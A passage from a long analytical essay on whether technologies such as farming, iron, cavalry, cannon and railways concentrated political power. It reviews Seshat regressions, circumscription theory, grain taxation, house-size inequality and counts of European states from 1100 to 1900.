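In many areas the scores stayed flat for centuries and then jumped, and they sometimes fell sharply. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases in complexity have been more common than decreases. This may be because people keep some of a large state's tools after it breaks up. Italians still had writing and coins after the fall of Rome, which would have made it easier to build another large state.

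### Seventeen possible causes

By 2022 the databank had grown to 35 areas, and the team used 373 societies to test rival explanations of why polities became larger and more complex. The three outcomes were size, levels of hierarchy, and specialized government. They tried 17 predictors, including the productivity of farming in tons per hectare, the time since farming became common, irrigation, trade, money, class divisions, human sacrifice, and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Of the two military predictors, one combined 46 variables on weapons, armor, fortifications and transport animals, and the other recorded whether a society had iron and cavalry.

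The test relies on the order of events. If farming makes polities larger, then productive farming in one century should help to predict larger polities in the next, even for someone who already knows how large they are now. In simplified form, the regression is

Yₜ₊₁ = a + bYₜ + gXₜ + error

where Y is the outcome, X is a possible cause, and t counts centuries. If g is reliably above zero, X carries information about the future that Y alone does not. The full version also allows for influence from nearby areas and from societies with related languages. The team ran every combination of predictors, more than 100,000 in all, and ranked them by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes each added term.

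Four predictors did consistently well.

| Predictor | Size | Levels of hierarchy | Specialized government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm productivity | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Time since farming became common | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | not significant |
| Variety of military technology | not significant | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Iron and cavalry | p < 0.000001 | p < 0.000001 | p < 0.000001 |

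The other thirteen predictors had weak effects, inconsistent effects or none. Models that combined farming with war scored 23 to 63 points better than models that combined farming with the need for someone to manage irrigation, roads or trade, which many scholars have argued is why states grew. Statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as decisive.

The best equation for size gives an idea of how much each cause mattered:

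Sizeₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2 Sizeₜ − 0.04 Sizeₜ² + 0.10 Productivity + 0.00002 Years + 0.16 IronCavalry

Size is on a logarithmic scale where 3 stands for a thousand people and 6 for a million. The last variable is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry and 2 for one that has both. If people have farmed for 3,000 years, harvest one ton per hectare, and have neither iron nor cavalry, size settles at 4.56, or about 36,000 people. Doubling the harvest raises this to about 125,000. Adding iron and cavalry instead raises it to about a million, with the polity reaching roughly 330,000 after four centuries. These numbers are very rough, because the published coefficients are rounded and small changes in them change the results a lot, but the military effect is much larger than the effect of doubling the harvest.

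The dates of the great empires agree with this. In each major part of Eurasia, empires of more than 3 million square kilometers appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. The delay after iron arrived varied much more, so cavalry may have mattered more than iron. Some historians think iron dispersed power. The regressions cannot separate the effects of cavalry and iron because both spread at nearly the same times.

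Hawaii is a clearer case. When James Cook's expedition arrived in 1778, four or more independent chiefdoms ruled the islands. Hawaiians had been farming there for centuries without anyone uniting the islands, but soon after Western weapons became available, one ruler, Kamehameha I, used them to conquer the whole archipelago.

On this evidence, farming was necessary for large states but did not create them by itself. That is a problem for the claim that general-purpose technologies concentrate power, because the strongest predictor in the test is partly a way of fighting. Mounted warfare also began among stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas, so large states cannot have caused it. *Rise of the war machines*, another study using Seshat, found that a polity's size and government were weak predictors of its military technology. World population, connections between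 regions, and earlier breakthroughs such as riding and ironworking were much better predictors.

### Missing entries and hidden causes

A 2019 paper led by the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse damaged Seshat's reputation. It concluded that belief in moralizing gods appeared after societies had grown to about a million people. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 490 of the 801 entries on these gods were blank, mostly for smaller societies, and that Whitehouse's team had treated every blank as evidence that the belief was absent. When the critics used only the known entries, the belief came before large societies. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper but maintains, in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, that correcting the errors hardly changes the main findings. Turchin,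 in *They call it coding errors*, noted that some of the project's critics run a rival databank, but this does not change the number of blank entries.

The studies of complexity handle gaps better. About 3,700 of the 21,000 entries in the 2018 data were missing. The researchers made many copies of the dataset, filled the gaps in each with different plausible values, and checked that the results held across the copies. Dropping the incomplete cases would have removed nearly half of all cases and left a single observation for Australia and Oceania. But the gaps are most common for small, early societies, which matter most for understanding how states began.

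Conquest also complicates the data, because when an empire takes over an area, Seshat assigns the empire's size to that area. Beheim and colleagues pointed out that this makes the population of the polity holding Sogdiana, in Central Asia, jump from a few thousand to around 20 million within a century. For a study of power, the jump is partly right, since a local center did disappear, but a single conquest can produce several such jumps. Sogdiana, Upper Egypt, Susiana in Iran and the Konya Plain in Anatolia are all Seshat areas, and Persia ruled all four around 500 BC. The terms for neighboring areas and related languages correct for some of this overlap, but there are still fewer independent cases than data points.

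The regressions account for about 90 percent of the variation in the three outcomes, but much of this is because polities usually resemble whatever was there a century earlier. Without the terms for past values, they account for between 58 and 71 percent. That is still high, but searching through 100,000 models makes chance findings more likely, and the p-values in the table don't fully correct for this.

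Turchin and colleagues call their causal conclusions provisional. Among other problems, they point to gaps in the data and note that a factor they did not measure could have caused an effect that their model attributes to something else. For iron and cavalry, Taagepera's explanation of the Persian empire suggests two good candidates, governors whom the king could dismiss and relay stations for messengers. Both appeared in the same region at about the same time as cavalry armies. The 2022 test included postal services only as part of a combined score with bridges, markets, drinking water and other public works, so a poor result for that score is weak evidence against relay stations.

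### Land with no way out

Carneiro argued that war produced larger polities only where the losers had nowhere to go. This argument, known as circumscription theory, may help explain why farming led to states much sooner in some places than in others.

He compared the Amazon basin with the coast of Peru. Amazonian villages fought often, but over revenge, women and prestige, because there was enough land even for the losers. On the Peruvian coast, farmers lived in 78 short, narrow valleys enclosed by mountains, sea and desert. As villages grew and split, they filled the valleys, and they were fighting over land before large-scale irrigation began. Terraces and irrigation then added new fields, but the population grew faster than the farmland, and wars became more frequent and more intense. A defeated village that wanted to stay had to pay tribute, which forced it to grow more food, and sometimes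 the victors absorbed it. Villages became chiefdoms, the strongest chiefdom took the whole valley, and stronger valleys conquered weaker ones until the Incas ruled them all.

Carneiro thought that conquerors created the food surplus by demanding it. Many scholars had assumed instead that farming automatically produced a surplus, which then supported rulers and craftsmen. He argued that Amazonian farmers could have grown a surplus but did not, and that several tribes began to do so when European settlers wanted to buy food.

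Stocker and Xiao (2019), in *Early State Formation*, reject Carneiro's theory completely. They object that he named no sites and cited no excavations for Mexico or China. They also deny that mountains or deserts trapped anyone, since the Aztecs crossed mountains to enter the Basin of Mexico and later marched armies back over them. They argue that the first states arose near river mouths with unusually rich supplies of fish and other wild food, and that the earliest large centers in Peru depended mainly on the sea and show little sign of major farming.

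The point about mountains is weak. An army can cross a mountain range and go home, but a defeated village needs good, undefended land on the other side. The evidence from Peru is a stronger objection, because Carneiro's theory starts with farmers running out of land. Stocker and Xiao also cite work by Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev, who concluded that independent villages rarely fought to conquer each other and that wars of conquest were a result of chiefdoms and states, not their cause. If so, the first step of Carneiro's theory fails even where land was scarce. But there is also evidence against the river-mouth theory, since Erlitou, which many archaeologists consider the first state in China, was hundreds of kilometers from the sea.

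By then, Carneiro (2012) had already accepted in *The Circumscription Theory* that the Olmec and the Maya had developed complex chiefdoms, if not full states, without tight barriers around them. He now thought that barriers sped up the process but that only war was essential. This version is easier to defend but harder to test, since a state that formed in open country no longer counts against it.

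Newer work suggests both sides may be partly right. *The Origins of States*, a blog post about a paper by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, reports that states formed sooner and more often in places that were rich in resources and hard to leave. The resources would attract people, as Stocker and Xiao argue, and the lack of good land elsewhere would keep them there when somebody began demanding tribute.

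### Grain and the tax collector

The economists Mayshar et al. (2019) think that the type of crop mattered more to the rise of states than the size of the harvest. In their account, cereals led to states because grain is easy to tax. It ripens at a known time, and farmers have to harvest it quickly and store it, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Roots such as cassava are harder to tax because farmers can leave them in the ground until they need them, and the roots rot soon after they are dug up.

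This theory does not require farmers to produce a surplus. *The Origin of the State*, a summary of the argument, describes a village that grows only as much grain as it needs to survive. A tax collector can still take part of the stored grain. The population will shrink, but the collector can keep taking grain year after year. The theory would also explain why productive farming did not lead to complex hierarchies in regions where people lived mainly on roots and tubers.

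A simple comparison can't easily test this, because a state might force its subjects to grow grain. The economists therefore looked for changes in farming that no local ruler had caused. One came after 1492, when ships carried maize, potatoes and cassava to the Old World and wheat to the New. The new crops changed how much food the land in each place could produce and how much better cereals grew there than roots. If surplus creates states, hierarchy should have increased where the land became more productive, but if taxable crops do, it should have increased where cereals gained an advantage over roots. The economists found that a greater advantage for cereals increased hierarchy and that the productivity of the land had no similar effect.

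In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) used records of 868 cultures and counted a culture as having a state if it had at least three levels of authority above the local community. They found states in 76 of the 462 cultures that depended mainly on grain (16 percent) and in 14 of the 376 that depended on other crops (4 percent). States were therefore about four times as common among grain growers, although five out of six grain-growing cultures had no state.

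Opie and Atkinson then tested which came first. They placed the cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how often each trait appeared or disappeared along the branches. In their best model, states sometimes developed in societies that grew grain, but never in societies without it. Taxation also appeared only in societies that grew grain, though the tax data covered just 83 societies. Having a state made a society about six times as likely to shift later to intensive farming, which uses methods such as irrigation to get more from each field. Intensive farming only doubled the chance of a later state. Much of the high productivity of early states may therefore have resulted from their power.

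The 14 states that did not depend on grain are a problem for the claim that no society without grain can develop a state, because each would have to descend from a grain-growing state that later changed crops. Most of the 14 were small states in tropical Africa whose people spoke Atlantic–Congo languages. When Opie and Atkinson analyzed that language family separately, they found no link between grain and states. *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses* argues more broadly that this method cannot identify what caused states to form. Opie and Atkinson also warn that a causal reading depends on the assumptions of their model.

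The 2022 Seshat test also included whether the main crop was a cereal, which did not help predict larger or more complex polities. The two results may not conflict, because grain could have helped the first small states form while having little effect on which of them grew into empires. If so, farming's effect on power depended on what people grew, and the claim that farming concentrated power is too broad.

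### The sizes of houses

A state is not the only form that concentrated power can take. A few families might dominate a village long before anyone conquers it, and archaeologists look for such families by comparing the sizes of houses. They summarize the differences with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between all pairs of houses divided by twice the average size:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

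Here n is the number of houses, x̄ is their average size, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The coefficient is 0 if all houses are the same size and approaches 1 if one household has nearly all the space. For four houses of 40, 60, 100 and 200 square meters, it is 0.325.

Kohler, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Greater post-Neolithic wealth disparities in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica*, calculated Gini coefficients of house size for 63 sites. The median was 0.17 for hunter-gatherers, 0.27 for small-scale farmers, and 0.35 for full agricultural societies. Inequality later rose further in Eurasia than in the Americas, which they attributed to large domestic animals. Oxen let richer households plow more land, and horses eventually made possible a class of mounted warriors who could build larger polities. The role of horses fits the importance of cavalry in the Seshat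 results.

*Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler et al., 2025) covered a much larger sample of more than 47,000 dwellings at over 1,100 sites. Lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after people began to grow crops. It developed where land had become scarcer than labor and where some settlements had grown much larger than those around them. Inequality within settlements outside these hierarchies stayed fairly low long after farming arrived.

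House sizes measure wealth better than they measure power. Teotihuacan, in central Mexico, had around 100,000 people and built some of the largest pyramids in the Americas, but Michael Smith and his colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of only 0.12 for its housing. Most of its people lived in large, well-built apartment compounds. Archaeologists disagree about whether a single ruler or a council governed the city, and they cannot tell from the houses alone.

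## Maps of European states from 1100 to 1900

Seshat's records do not allow a count of polities, and small polities barely affect Taagepera's effective number. A better count is possible for Europe from the twelfth century onward, because surviving documents and maps show who taxed whom, even in very small territories.

The best-known explanation of what happened there comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war". Rulers needed money for war, which they got by taxing the people they controlled and by favoring merchants and bankers who could lend to them. In Tilly's account, tax offices and central administrations were by-products of preparing for war, and nobody set out to build a national state. As cannon, fortresses and standing armies became more expensive, small states could no longer pay for them. Large states conquered the small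 ones and used their revenues to fight the next war.

Tilly's 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, allowed for exceptions, since rich city-states could hire the soldiers they lacked. A post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva argues that readers wrongly reduce the book to "more war, more state". In the book, Tilly asked why Europe had such different kinds of states for so long before they became alike.

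The numbers behind this account are rough. *The Emergence of European States* (Merchants and Mechanics, 2018) gives between 80 and 500 states in 1490, depending on the definition, and about 30 in 1890, a fall of between 60 and 95 percent. *A Millennium of European State Formation* (Stuurman, 1995) starts from more than 1,000 around the year 900 or 1000. Later works also report Tilly's counts differently. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) cites him for 200 states in 1500 and 25 in 1918, while *Tilly Goes to Church* (Grzymala-Busse, 2023) cites him for 500 in 1500 and 20 in 1900.

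Comparing two dates four centuries apart also doesn't show when the states disappeared, and any claim about technology depends on that timing. Cannon might help explain a fall around 1550, but steam power came too late to have caused it.

### Mapping every state

In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2017) set out to track every European state between 1100 and 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it was not occupied by a foreign army, could collect taxes, and had its own executive. Lübeck enters his data in 1226, when it gained the right to collect taxes and tolls. Granada drops out when Castile and Aragon conquer it. All the lands of one ruler count as a single state, however scattered, but they become several states if his heirs divide them.

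Abramson started from two digital atlases, Centennia and Euratlas. Both leave out many small principalities, church territories and city-states, so he added these from older maps. For example, the digital atlases show Nassau, in western Germany, as a single state throughout. Nassau became a state in 1160, but two brothers divided it in 1255, and a further division in 1303 made it four states. One of the four then conquered two of the others, in 1328 and 1394.

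Using Abramson's data, Cederman and colleagues count 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790, a fall of only 18 percent over three centuries of cannon, printing and ocean-going ships.

The average size of a European state grew from about 33,000 square kilometers in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states raised that average. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometers in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, when at least half of Europe's states were smaller than Malta is today.

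The number of states also fell much too little to double their average area. Going from 263 states to 215 on the same land raises the average by 22 percent. Most of the remaining increase presumably came from large states taking land that no state on the map had held before, as Russia did on its southern and eastern frontiers.

### Why small states lasted

If costly war weeded out small states, they should have had shorter lives than large ones. Abramson tested this with a survival model. In simplified form, it is

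risk of ending = baseline risk at that age × Size^δ

If δ is zero, a state's size does not affect its risk of ending in any given year. If δ is 0.1, a state a thousand times larger than another has about twice the risk. Tilly's account implies a negative δ, at least once artillery had spread, but Abramson found a positive one. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. When he let δ vary by half century and by century, it did not differ reliably from its average in any period.

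His explanation is that before mass conscription, money mattered more than territory because rulers could hire soldiers. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, about three times the estimated size of the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War, a century and a half later. Towns also fought in leagues, but these were clumsy. The Swabian League, an alliance of German towns, lost a battle in 1388 partly because some forty commissioners had to agree on its maneuvers.

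The map supports the link with towns. Abramson compared an urban core (roughly Germany, the Low Countries and northern Italy) with the rest of Europe. The number of states rose in both until the early thirteenth century. It then kept rising in the core, but elsewhere it leveled off and began to fall in the early fifteenth century.

This could mean that towns kept Europe divided, or that division helped towns grow. Abramson used changes in climate to separate the two explanations. As Europe's temperature slowly shifted, some places became better for growing wheat and others worse, and places with more wheat could feed larger towns. He divided the map into squares of 10,000 square kilometers and estimated how many states formed where the climate had favored towns. Doubling a square's urban population added 0.4 to 0.9 states. The effect grew when he held the number of towns constant, so it is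 not simply the result of new towns becoming city-states.

The method assumes that the wheat climate affected the number of states only through towns. That is doubtful, since Mayshar and his colleagues argue that grain itself makes taxation easier, and a local lord with taxable grain has a better chance of staying independent. Abramson calculated that his result holds if this direct effect is no more than about a third as large as the effect of towns.

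If he is right, economic growth increased the number of centers of power in the richest part of Europe for about six centuries, which counts against the view that new technology concentrates power by making societies richer.

### Whether war enlarged states

Cederman and colleagues object that Abramson never used data on wars. They combined his border data, recorded every five years, with a catalog of conflicts that killed at least 32 people, and identified 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790.

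Another measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of Europe's land held by each state, rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. The effective number of states by area, which is the inverse of that sum, therefore fell from about 11 to 4.3, or by 61 percent, while the raw count on the same maps fell by 18 percent. A few states became very large, and most of the small ones survived.

But much of the rise in concentration comes from a single country, Russia. Cederman and colleagues define Europe as reaching to the Urals, and Russia today covers nearly 40 percent of that area. Its squared share alone is about 0.15, out of a total of 0.17 after the Soviet breakup. Russian conquests on the Volga had not made power any more concentrated in the Rhineland or Tuscany by 1700.

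To test whether war caused the growth, the study sorted each state's gains into land taken from an enemy during or just after a war, land gained peacefully from another state, and land that no state had held. Prussia grew mainly through war. After 1490, France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war, although it had fought for Burgundy and Brittany shortly before. The Habsburgs grew first through marriage and later by defeating the Ottomans.

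The main test covers every ordered pair of states in every five-year period, for more than three million observations in all. Larger states gained land from smaller ones much faster in war than in peace. States that had already won land in war went on to win more, and those that had lost land went on to lose more. These patterns held after controlling for distance, terrain, coastline and each state's age. Most of the land that changed hands during wars also appears in peace treaties, which makes it less likely that the transfers merely coincided with the wars.

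They concede to Abramson that large states ended more often overall, and that there is little sign of a "Darwinian" process in which conquest eliminated small states. But they found that small states ended far more often than large ones in wartime, while the reverse was true in peacetime. Many states ended through marriage or inheritance, which Abramson's survival model does not separate from conquest. They also acknowledge that war and state size affect each other, so their regressions cannot fully isolate the effect of war.

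This is good evidence that war helped large states grow. It is much weaker evidence about technology, because none of these models includes a measure of weapons. Tilly's argument depends on new weapons making war more expensive and on expensive war favoring large states, but Cederman and colleagues tested only whether war favored large states.

### Popes and border lords

Grzymala-Busse thinks both sides start too late. In her account, medieval popes deliberately kept central Europe divided. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, the Hohenstaufen emperors, who ruled Germany, tried to hold both northern Italy and Sicily, which would have surrounded the pope's lands. Popes excommunicated them, paid their enemies, and launched crusades against them. One pope sold the English king the right to invade Sicily for 90,000 pounds, and when the king failed to pay, the papacy gave it to a French prince.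 While the emperors fought in Italy, German princes and Italian towns took over local government. The dynasty ended in 1268, but the princes and towns kept their power for centuries. The popes mostly needed the kings of France and England as allies or neutrals, and those countries became centralized much earlier.

To test this, she divided western Christendom into squares 100 kilometers wide and counted the state borders crossing each one. A typical square had about two borders, and between 1000 and 1350 each additional papal conflict was associated with 0.14 to 0.18 more. Wars among secular rulers made no reliable difference. After 1450, papal conflicts overlapped so closely with the spread of Protestantism that she could not separate their effects. Comparing each square with itself over time rules out fixed causes such as mountains, but popes may have chosen to fight in places where the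 emperor's authority was already weakening.

All these maps also leave out the power the Church held within states. Just before Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, the Church owned about 25 percent of the land in England, while the crown owned 6 percent. It had its own courts and answered to Rome. When Henry broke with the pope and took the monasteries' land, England lost an independent center of power, but its borders stayed the same.

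Acharya and Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, explain fixed borders as a cartel. In their model, rulers sell protection, courts and other government services in exchange for taxes. For example, suppose two capitals stand at the ends of a road of length 1, with villages all along it, and governing a village costs a ruler 10 times its distance from the capital. If each village will pay at most 4, each ruler can profitably govern only up to a distance of 0.4, and nobody governs the middle. If trade grows and villages will pay 8, each ruler can reach 0.8, and the two compete for every village between 0.2 and 0.8. A village at 0.4 would cost the nearer ruler 4 and the farther one 6, so the nearer ruler can charge it at most 6 without losing it to the other.

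Both rulers would earn more if they agreed on a border at the midpoint, because each could then charge 8 everywhere on their own side. The agreement holds if they care enough about future revenue:

δ ≥ max(L₁, L₂) / (L₁ + L₂)

Here δ is how much a ruler values next year's revenue relative to this year's, and L₁ and L₂ are the two rulers' yearly losses from competition. If the losses are equal, a deal requires δ of at least 0.5. If they are 60 and 40, it requires at least 0.6, so deals are easier between rulers with similar losses. In an extension with more than two rulers, small states survive because annexing one would put a ruler's agreements with other neighbors at risk.

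Their main example is the border between England and Scotland. In 1528 the Armstrong family, who lived in a strip that both kingdoms claimed, had 3,000 armed men. Such families stole cattle on one side of the border and sold them on the other. In 1552 the two governments agreed on a line through the strip, with the French ambassador as arbiter, and over the following decades they broke the power of the border lords. The final crackdown, which included hundreds of executions, came after 1603, when the same king ruled both countries, so it is weaker evidence for a cartel.

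In this model, better armies and administration make borders firmer but don't necessarily reduce the number of states. They may still reduce the number of centers of power. England and Scotland remained two states, but the Armstrongs, whom nobody had been able to control, lost their independence. Gunpowder was also used by very different political systems. Acharya and Lee point out that the Ottomans, the Mughals and the Qing used it to build empires that claimed to rule the world.

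### The collapse after 1790

If Abramson's count for 1790 and the blog's figure for 1890 are comparable, the number of European states fell by 86 percent between those years, from 215 to about 30. It had fallen by 18 percent in the previous three centuries. This looks like strong evidence for the escalation claim, since steam power spread during the same period.

Most of the fall in the number of states came too early for steam to explain it. Most of the small states were in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of German principalities, church lands and free cities. In 1803 the Empire compensated princes who had lost land west of the Rhine to French armies by giving them nearly all the church states and most of the free cities. In 1806 Napoleon's German allies left the Empire and absorbed many of their smaller neighbors, and the last emperor dissolved the Empire. The governments that defeated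 Napoleon did not restore the small states, and the German Confederation they created in 1815 had 39 members.

Adding about ten Italian states and the rest of Europe gives a total of roughly 60 states. By this count, about 155 of the 185 states that disappeared between 1790 and 1890 were gone by 1815, twenty years before Germany's first steam railway opened.

The rest of the fall happened in the railway age. The kingdom of Piedmont, with French help, defeated Austria in 1859 and united most of Italy by 1861, adding Venice in 1866 and Rome in 1870. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and annexed Hanover, Frankfurt and several other states, including Nassau, which had first appeared in Abramson's data seven centuries earlier. The south German states joined Prussia in a German Empire in 1871. Trains carried troops in these wars, so steam may have contributed to the fall, but it could account for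 at most the last halving, from about 60 states to 30.

Napoleon better explains the larger fall. Cederman and colleagues found that concentration by area increased massively during his wars and stayed above 0.3 for the rest of the nineteenth century, which means an effective number of states below 3.3. His wars fit Tilly's account, and the princes who gained from them had good reason to keep what they had taken. But France's advantage came largely from conscripting its citizens on a new scale, which was a political change more than a technological one.

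Nationalism helped to unite Italy and Germany, where people who saw themselves as one nation lived under many rulers, and to break up the Habsburg and Ottoman empires, where one ruler governed many nations. Concentration in Europe fell to about 0.22 between the world wars, rose briefly to 0.37 during Hitler's conquests, and fell to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. The last figure is equivalent to an effective number of nearly 6, about the same as in the early seventeenth century. Cederman and colleagues admit that Tilly's theory cannot explain this reversal. Acharya and Lee doubt that nationalism had much to do with the earlier growth of states, since France had conquered most of its territory long before most of its people thought of themselves as French.

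### What counts as a state

The collapse is much smaller when states are counted differently. *Political Geography and Pre-Industrial Development* (Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2019) also uses the Centennia atlas, but counts only the highest authority with real control over each place where a city ever stood. By this rule, the number of states peaked around 1400 and then declined. It was lowest during the Thirty Years' War, when Sweden occupied much of Germany, and stayed at about 35 from 1648 to 1850, except for a brief dip under Napoleon. On this count, the main consolidation ended more than a century before steam power spread, and the hundreds of small states that Napoleon's allies absorbed hardly appear.

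Cervellati and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in the number of states to a single cause, the growing value of trade under reliable laws. At first, towns far from any capital find it worthwhile to break away, and kings are too weak to stop them. When trade becomes valuable enough, kings find it worthwhile to pay for courts and officials throughout their lands, and the stronger states that result absorb the towns. When the value of trade is in a middle range, each king modernizes only if the others do, so an accident could start the whole process. If the model is right, the same steady economic growth first dispersed power and then concentrated it. The model fits their own count of states well, but it fits Abramson's less well because the small states in that count last until 1790.

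The two counts differ mainly on the Holy Roman Empire. Abramson includes its abbeys and free cities because they collected their own taxes. Many had only a few thousand people, and a neighboring prince with an army could have overruled them whenever the emperor and the other princes allowed it. Some of his 215 states hardly qualify as centers of power, so the number of such centers fell less after 1790 than his count did. The effective number mostly avoids this problem.

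Large states raise the opposite problem, because counting each one as a single center of power may miss independent provinces inside it. *From universal Christianity to the sovereign western state* describes early modern monarchies as collections of principalities with different laws, languages and cultures, held together mainly by a shared ruler. Abramson counts each collection as one state, although a province with its own laws and assembly could often refuse its king. Another post on Duck of Minerva criticizes Tilly for calling such polities states, because the term hides the overlapping layers of authority inside them. If these provinces had real independence, Europe had more centers of power in 1500 than any of these counts suggests, and many of them disappeared without any change on the map.

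The unifications of Italy and Germany left different amounts of power with the states they joined together. Piedmont extended its own constitution to the rest of Italy and governed the provinces through officials sent from the capital. The German Empire was a federation of 25 states, most of which kept their own princes. Bavaria kept its own king, railways and postal service, and commanded its own army in peacetime.

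## Studies of single technologies: iron, gunpowder, printing and railways

Maps show when Europe's small states disappeared, but not why. Between 1100 and 1900, cannon, printing presses, ocean-going ships and banks spread across Europe, towns grew, and taxes rose. Anything that increased steadily over those centuries will correlate with the falling number of states, even if it had no effect on them. A better test compares places that got a technology at different times or were affected by it to different degrees.

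### Comparing places instead of centuries

Suppose two regions each had 40 polities in 1400. Cannon reached one of them in 1450 and the other only in 1550. If the early adopter had 28 polities left in 1500 and the late adopter had 36, the estimated effect of cannon is

(28 − 40) − (36 − 40) = −8

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. The late adopter lost four polities without any cannon, so trade, taxes and everything else would probably have eliminated about four in the early adopter as well. That leaves eight to attribute to cannon. The estimate is valid only if the two regions would have changed alike without cannon. Nobody can observe that, but a researcher can check whether the number of polities followed similar trends in both regions before 1450.

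Conquest can also make the estimate too small. If a king in the early region uses cannon to take four cities in the late region, the technology has eliminated polities in a place that had not adopted it. The calculation counts those four losses as ones that would have happened without cannon.

In *Learning When to Fight*, Tchaouchev (2025) studied how sieges in Western and Central Europe changed after Ottoman cannon broke the walls of Constantinople in 1453. Detailed reports reached nearby places first, so he used transport costs from the city to estimate each region's exposure to the news. He collected 357 sieges between 1443 and 1463. Regions one standard deviation closer to Constantinople had about one fewer siege in the decade after its fall, and the effect faded as the news reached everybody. He argues that defenders who knew their walls could fail were more willing to surrender. If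 so, fewer sieges did not mean more independence, since towns could lose their independence by surrendering without a fight.

### Iron after the bronze kingdoms

Bronze favored a small group at the top. It is an alloy of copper and tin, which seldom occur near each other. Tin is also scarce, so bronze weapons were expensive, and a ruler who controlled the supply could arm his own followers and few others. Barcelona School of Economics' *Metal trade, cities, and the rise of inequality* summarizes a paper by Matthias Flueckiger and three co-authors that treats bronze as the turning point between farming villages and the first cities. They emphasize trade more than weapons. Metal had to travel long distances between mines and farmland, and whoever held a bottleneck on the route could tax it.

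Iron ore is common, and Turner (2020), in *Anvil Age Economy*, notes that smiths could produce iron at a much lower cost than bronze. The economic historian Patrick Fitzsimmons argues that this gave ordinary people more capacity for violence relative to their rulers. Subjects could revolt, and peoples on the fringes could invade, so large states broke into smaller ones. He tested this with a two-way fixed effects model, which extends difference-in-differences to many places and dates:

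States = place effect + period effect + b × Iron + error

The place effect controls for fixed differences between regions, and the period effect controls for changes that happened everywhere at once. The coefficient b is the change in the number of states when a region adopted iron, compared with regions that had not yet done so. Fitzsimmons estimates that the number of states more than doubled. He presented the argument again in 2025 on Broadstreet, a blog about historical political economy.

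The claim that iron multiplied centers of power is the clearest of its kind for any general-purpose technology, but the Late Bronze Age collapse could explain the same change. ACOUP's *The Late Bronze Age Collapse, A Very Brief Introduction* (2026), from a blog on ancient and military history, describes a series of destructions between about 1220 and 1170 BC in which the major states of the eastern Mediterranean and Middle East collapsed or severely declined. Iron became common only from about 1200 BC, so cheap iron weapons can hardly have started the collapse, though they may have kept kingdoms from forming again. The model's period effect would absorb a collapse that hit every region equally, but this one was uneven. Many sites in its path escaped destruction, and others declined slowly. If the worst-hit regions also adopted iron early, the model's estimate of iron's effect would include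 the effect of the collapse.

The date of adoption is also hard to determine. Turner uses the archaeologist Radomír Pleiner's four stages. Iron began as an exotic metal for rulers, then became a costly prestige metal, and specialist smelters made weapons and tools on a large scale only in the third stage. A researcher who dates adoption from the earliest iron dagger in a royal tomb is therefore studying an elite good. Researchers can count early states in only a limited number of eastern Mediterranean regions, so the margin of error around a doubling is probably wide.

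*When technology levels* (Castañeda Garza 2026) tests for the same leveling effect in wealth, using Gini coefficients from archaeological settlements. Iron was associated with a Gini coefficient about 0.07 to 0.10 lower within the same locality, after controlling for how easily rulers could seize the harvest. That is a large difference compared with the median of 0.35 for full agricultural societies in the 2017 study of house sizes. Bronze, the plow, cavalry and writing had no detectable effect. An event study, which follows settlements before and after iron arrived, gave a similar result. Castañeda Garza calls the findings exploratory, and they come mostly from the Iron Age Mediterranean and Britain. They also concern inequality within settlements, which could be low even where the settlements paid tribute to an emperor.

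The archaeologist Lori Khatchadourian points out in *Empires of Iron* that iron, supposedly a democratic metal, was helping to sustain the Assyrian and Persian empires by the time smiths had learned to make iron that was better than bronze, in the first millennium BC. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) credits iron with speeding up the trend toward larger and more stratified societies. The Seshat regressions are consistent with this, since iron and cavalry together were the strongest predictor of large polities.

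Both readings could be right about different centuries. Breakup came early in the Iron Age, and empires larger than any Bronze Age kingdom followed several hundred years later. Cheap weapons let villages arm themselves, but they also let kings, who had more people to call on, arm tens of thousands of conscripts. On this view, iron dispersed power until rulers learned to recruit, supply and command very large armies. No study has yet measured both phases with one method.

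### Cannon, walls and the cost of independence

The data on gunpowder are better because fortifications last and European archives record borders. Medieval city walls were built tall and thin to keep soldiers out, and they usually worked. Cannon changed that over roughly a century. European armies used them by 1346, but early guns did little damage to walls. By the 1430s and 1440s large bombards were helping the French king retake towns from the English. The Neapolitan fortress of Monte San Giovanni, which had withstood medieval sieges of up to seven years, fell to French artillery in hours. Around 1525 Italian engineers settled on a defense against cannon, the trace italienne, a low, thick, star-shaped wall whose corners let defenders fire on every approach.

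The new walls held, but they cost far more than most cities could afford. In 1553 Siena finished its walls before the Florentine army arrived, but it had too little money left to hire soldiers to defend them and soon surrendered.

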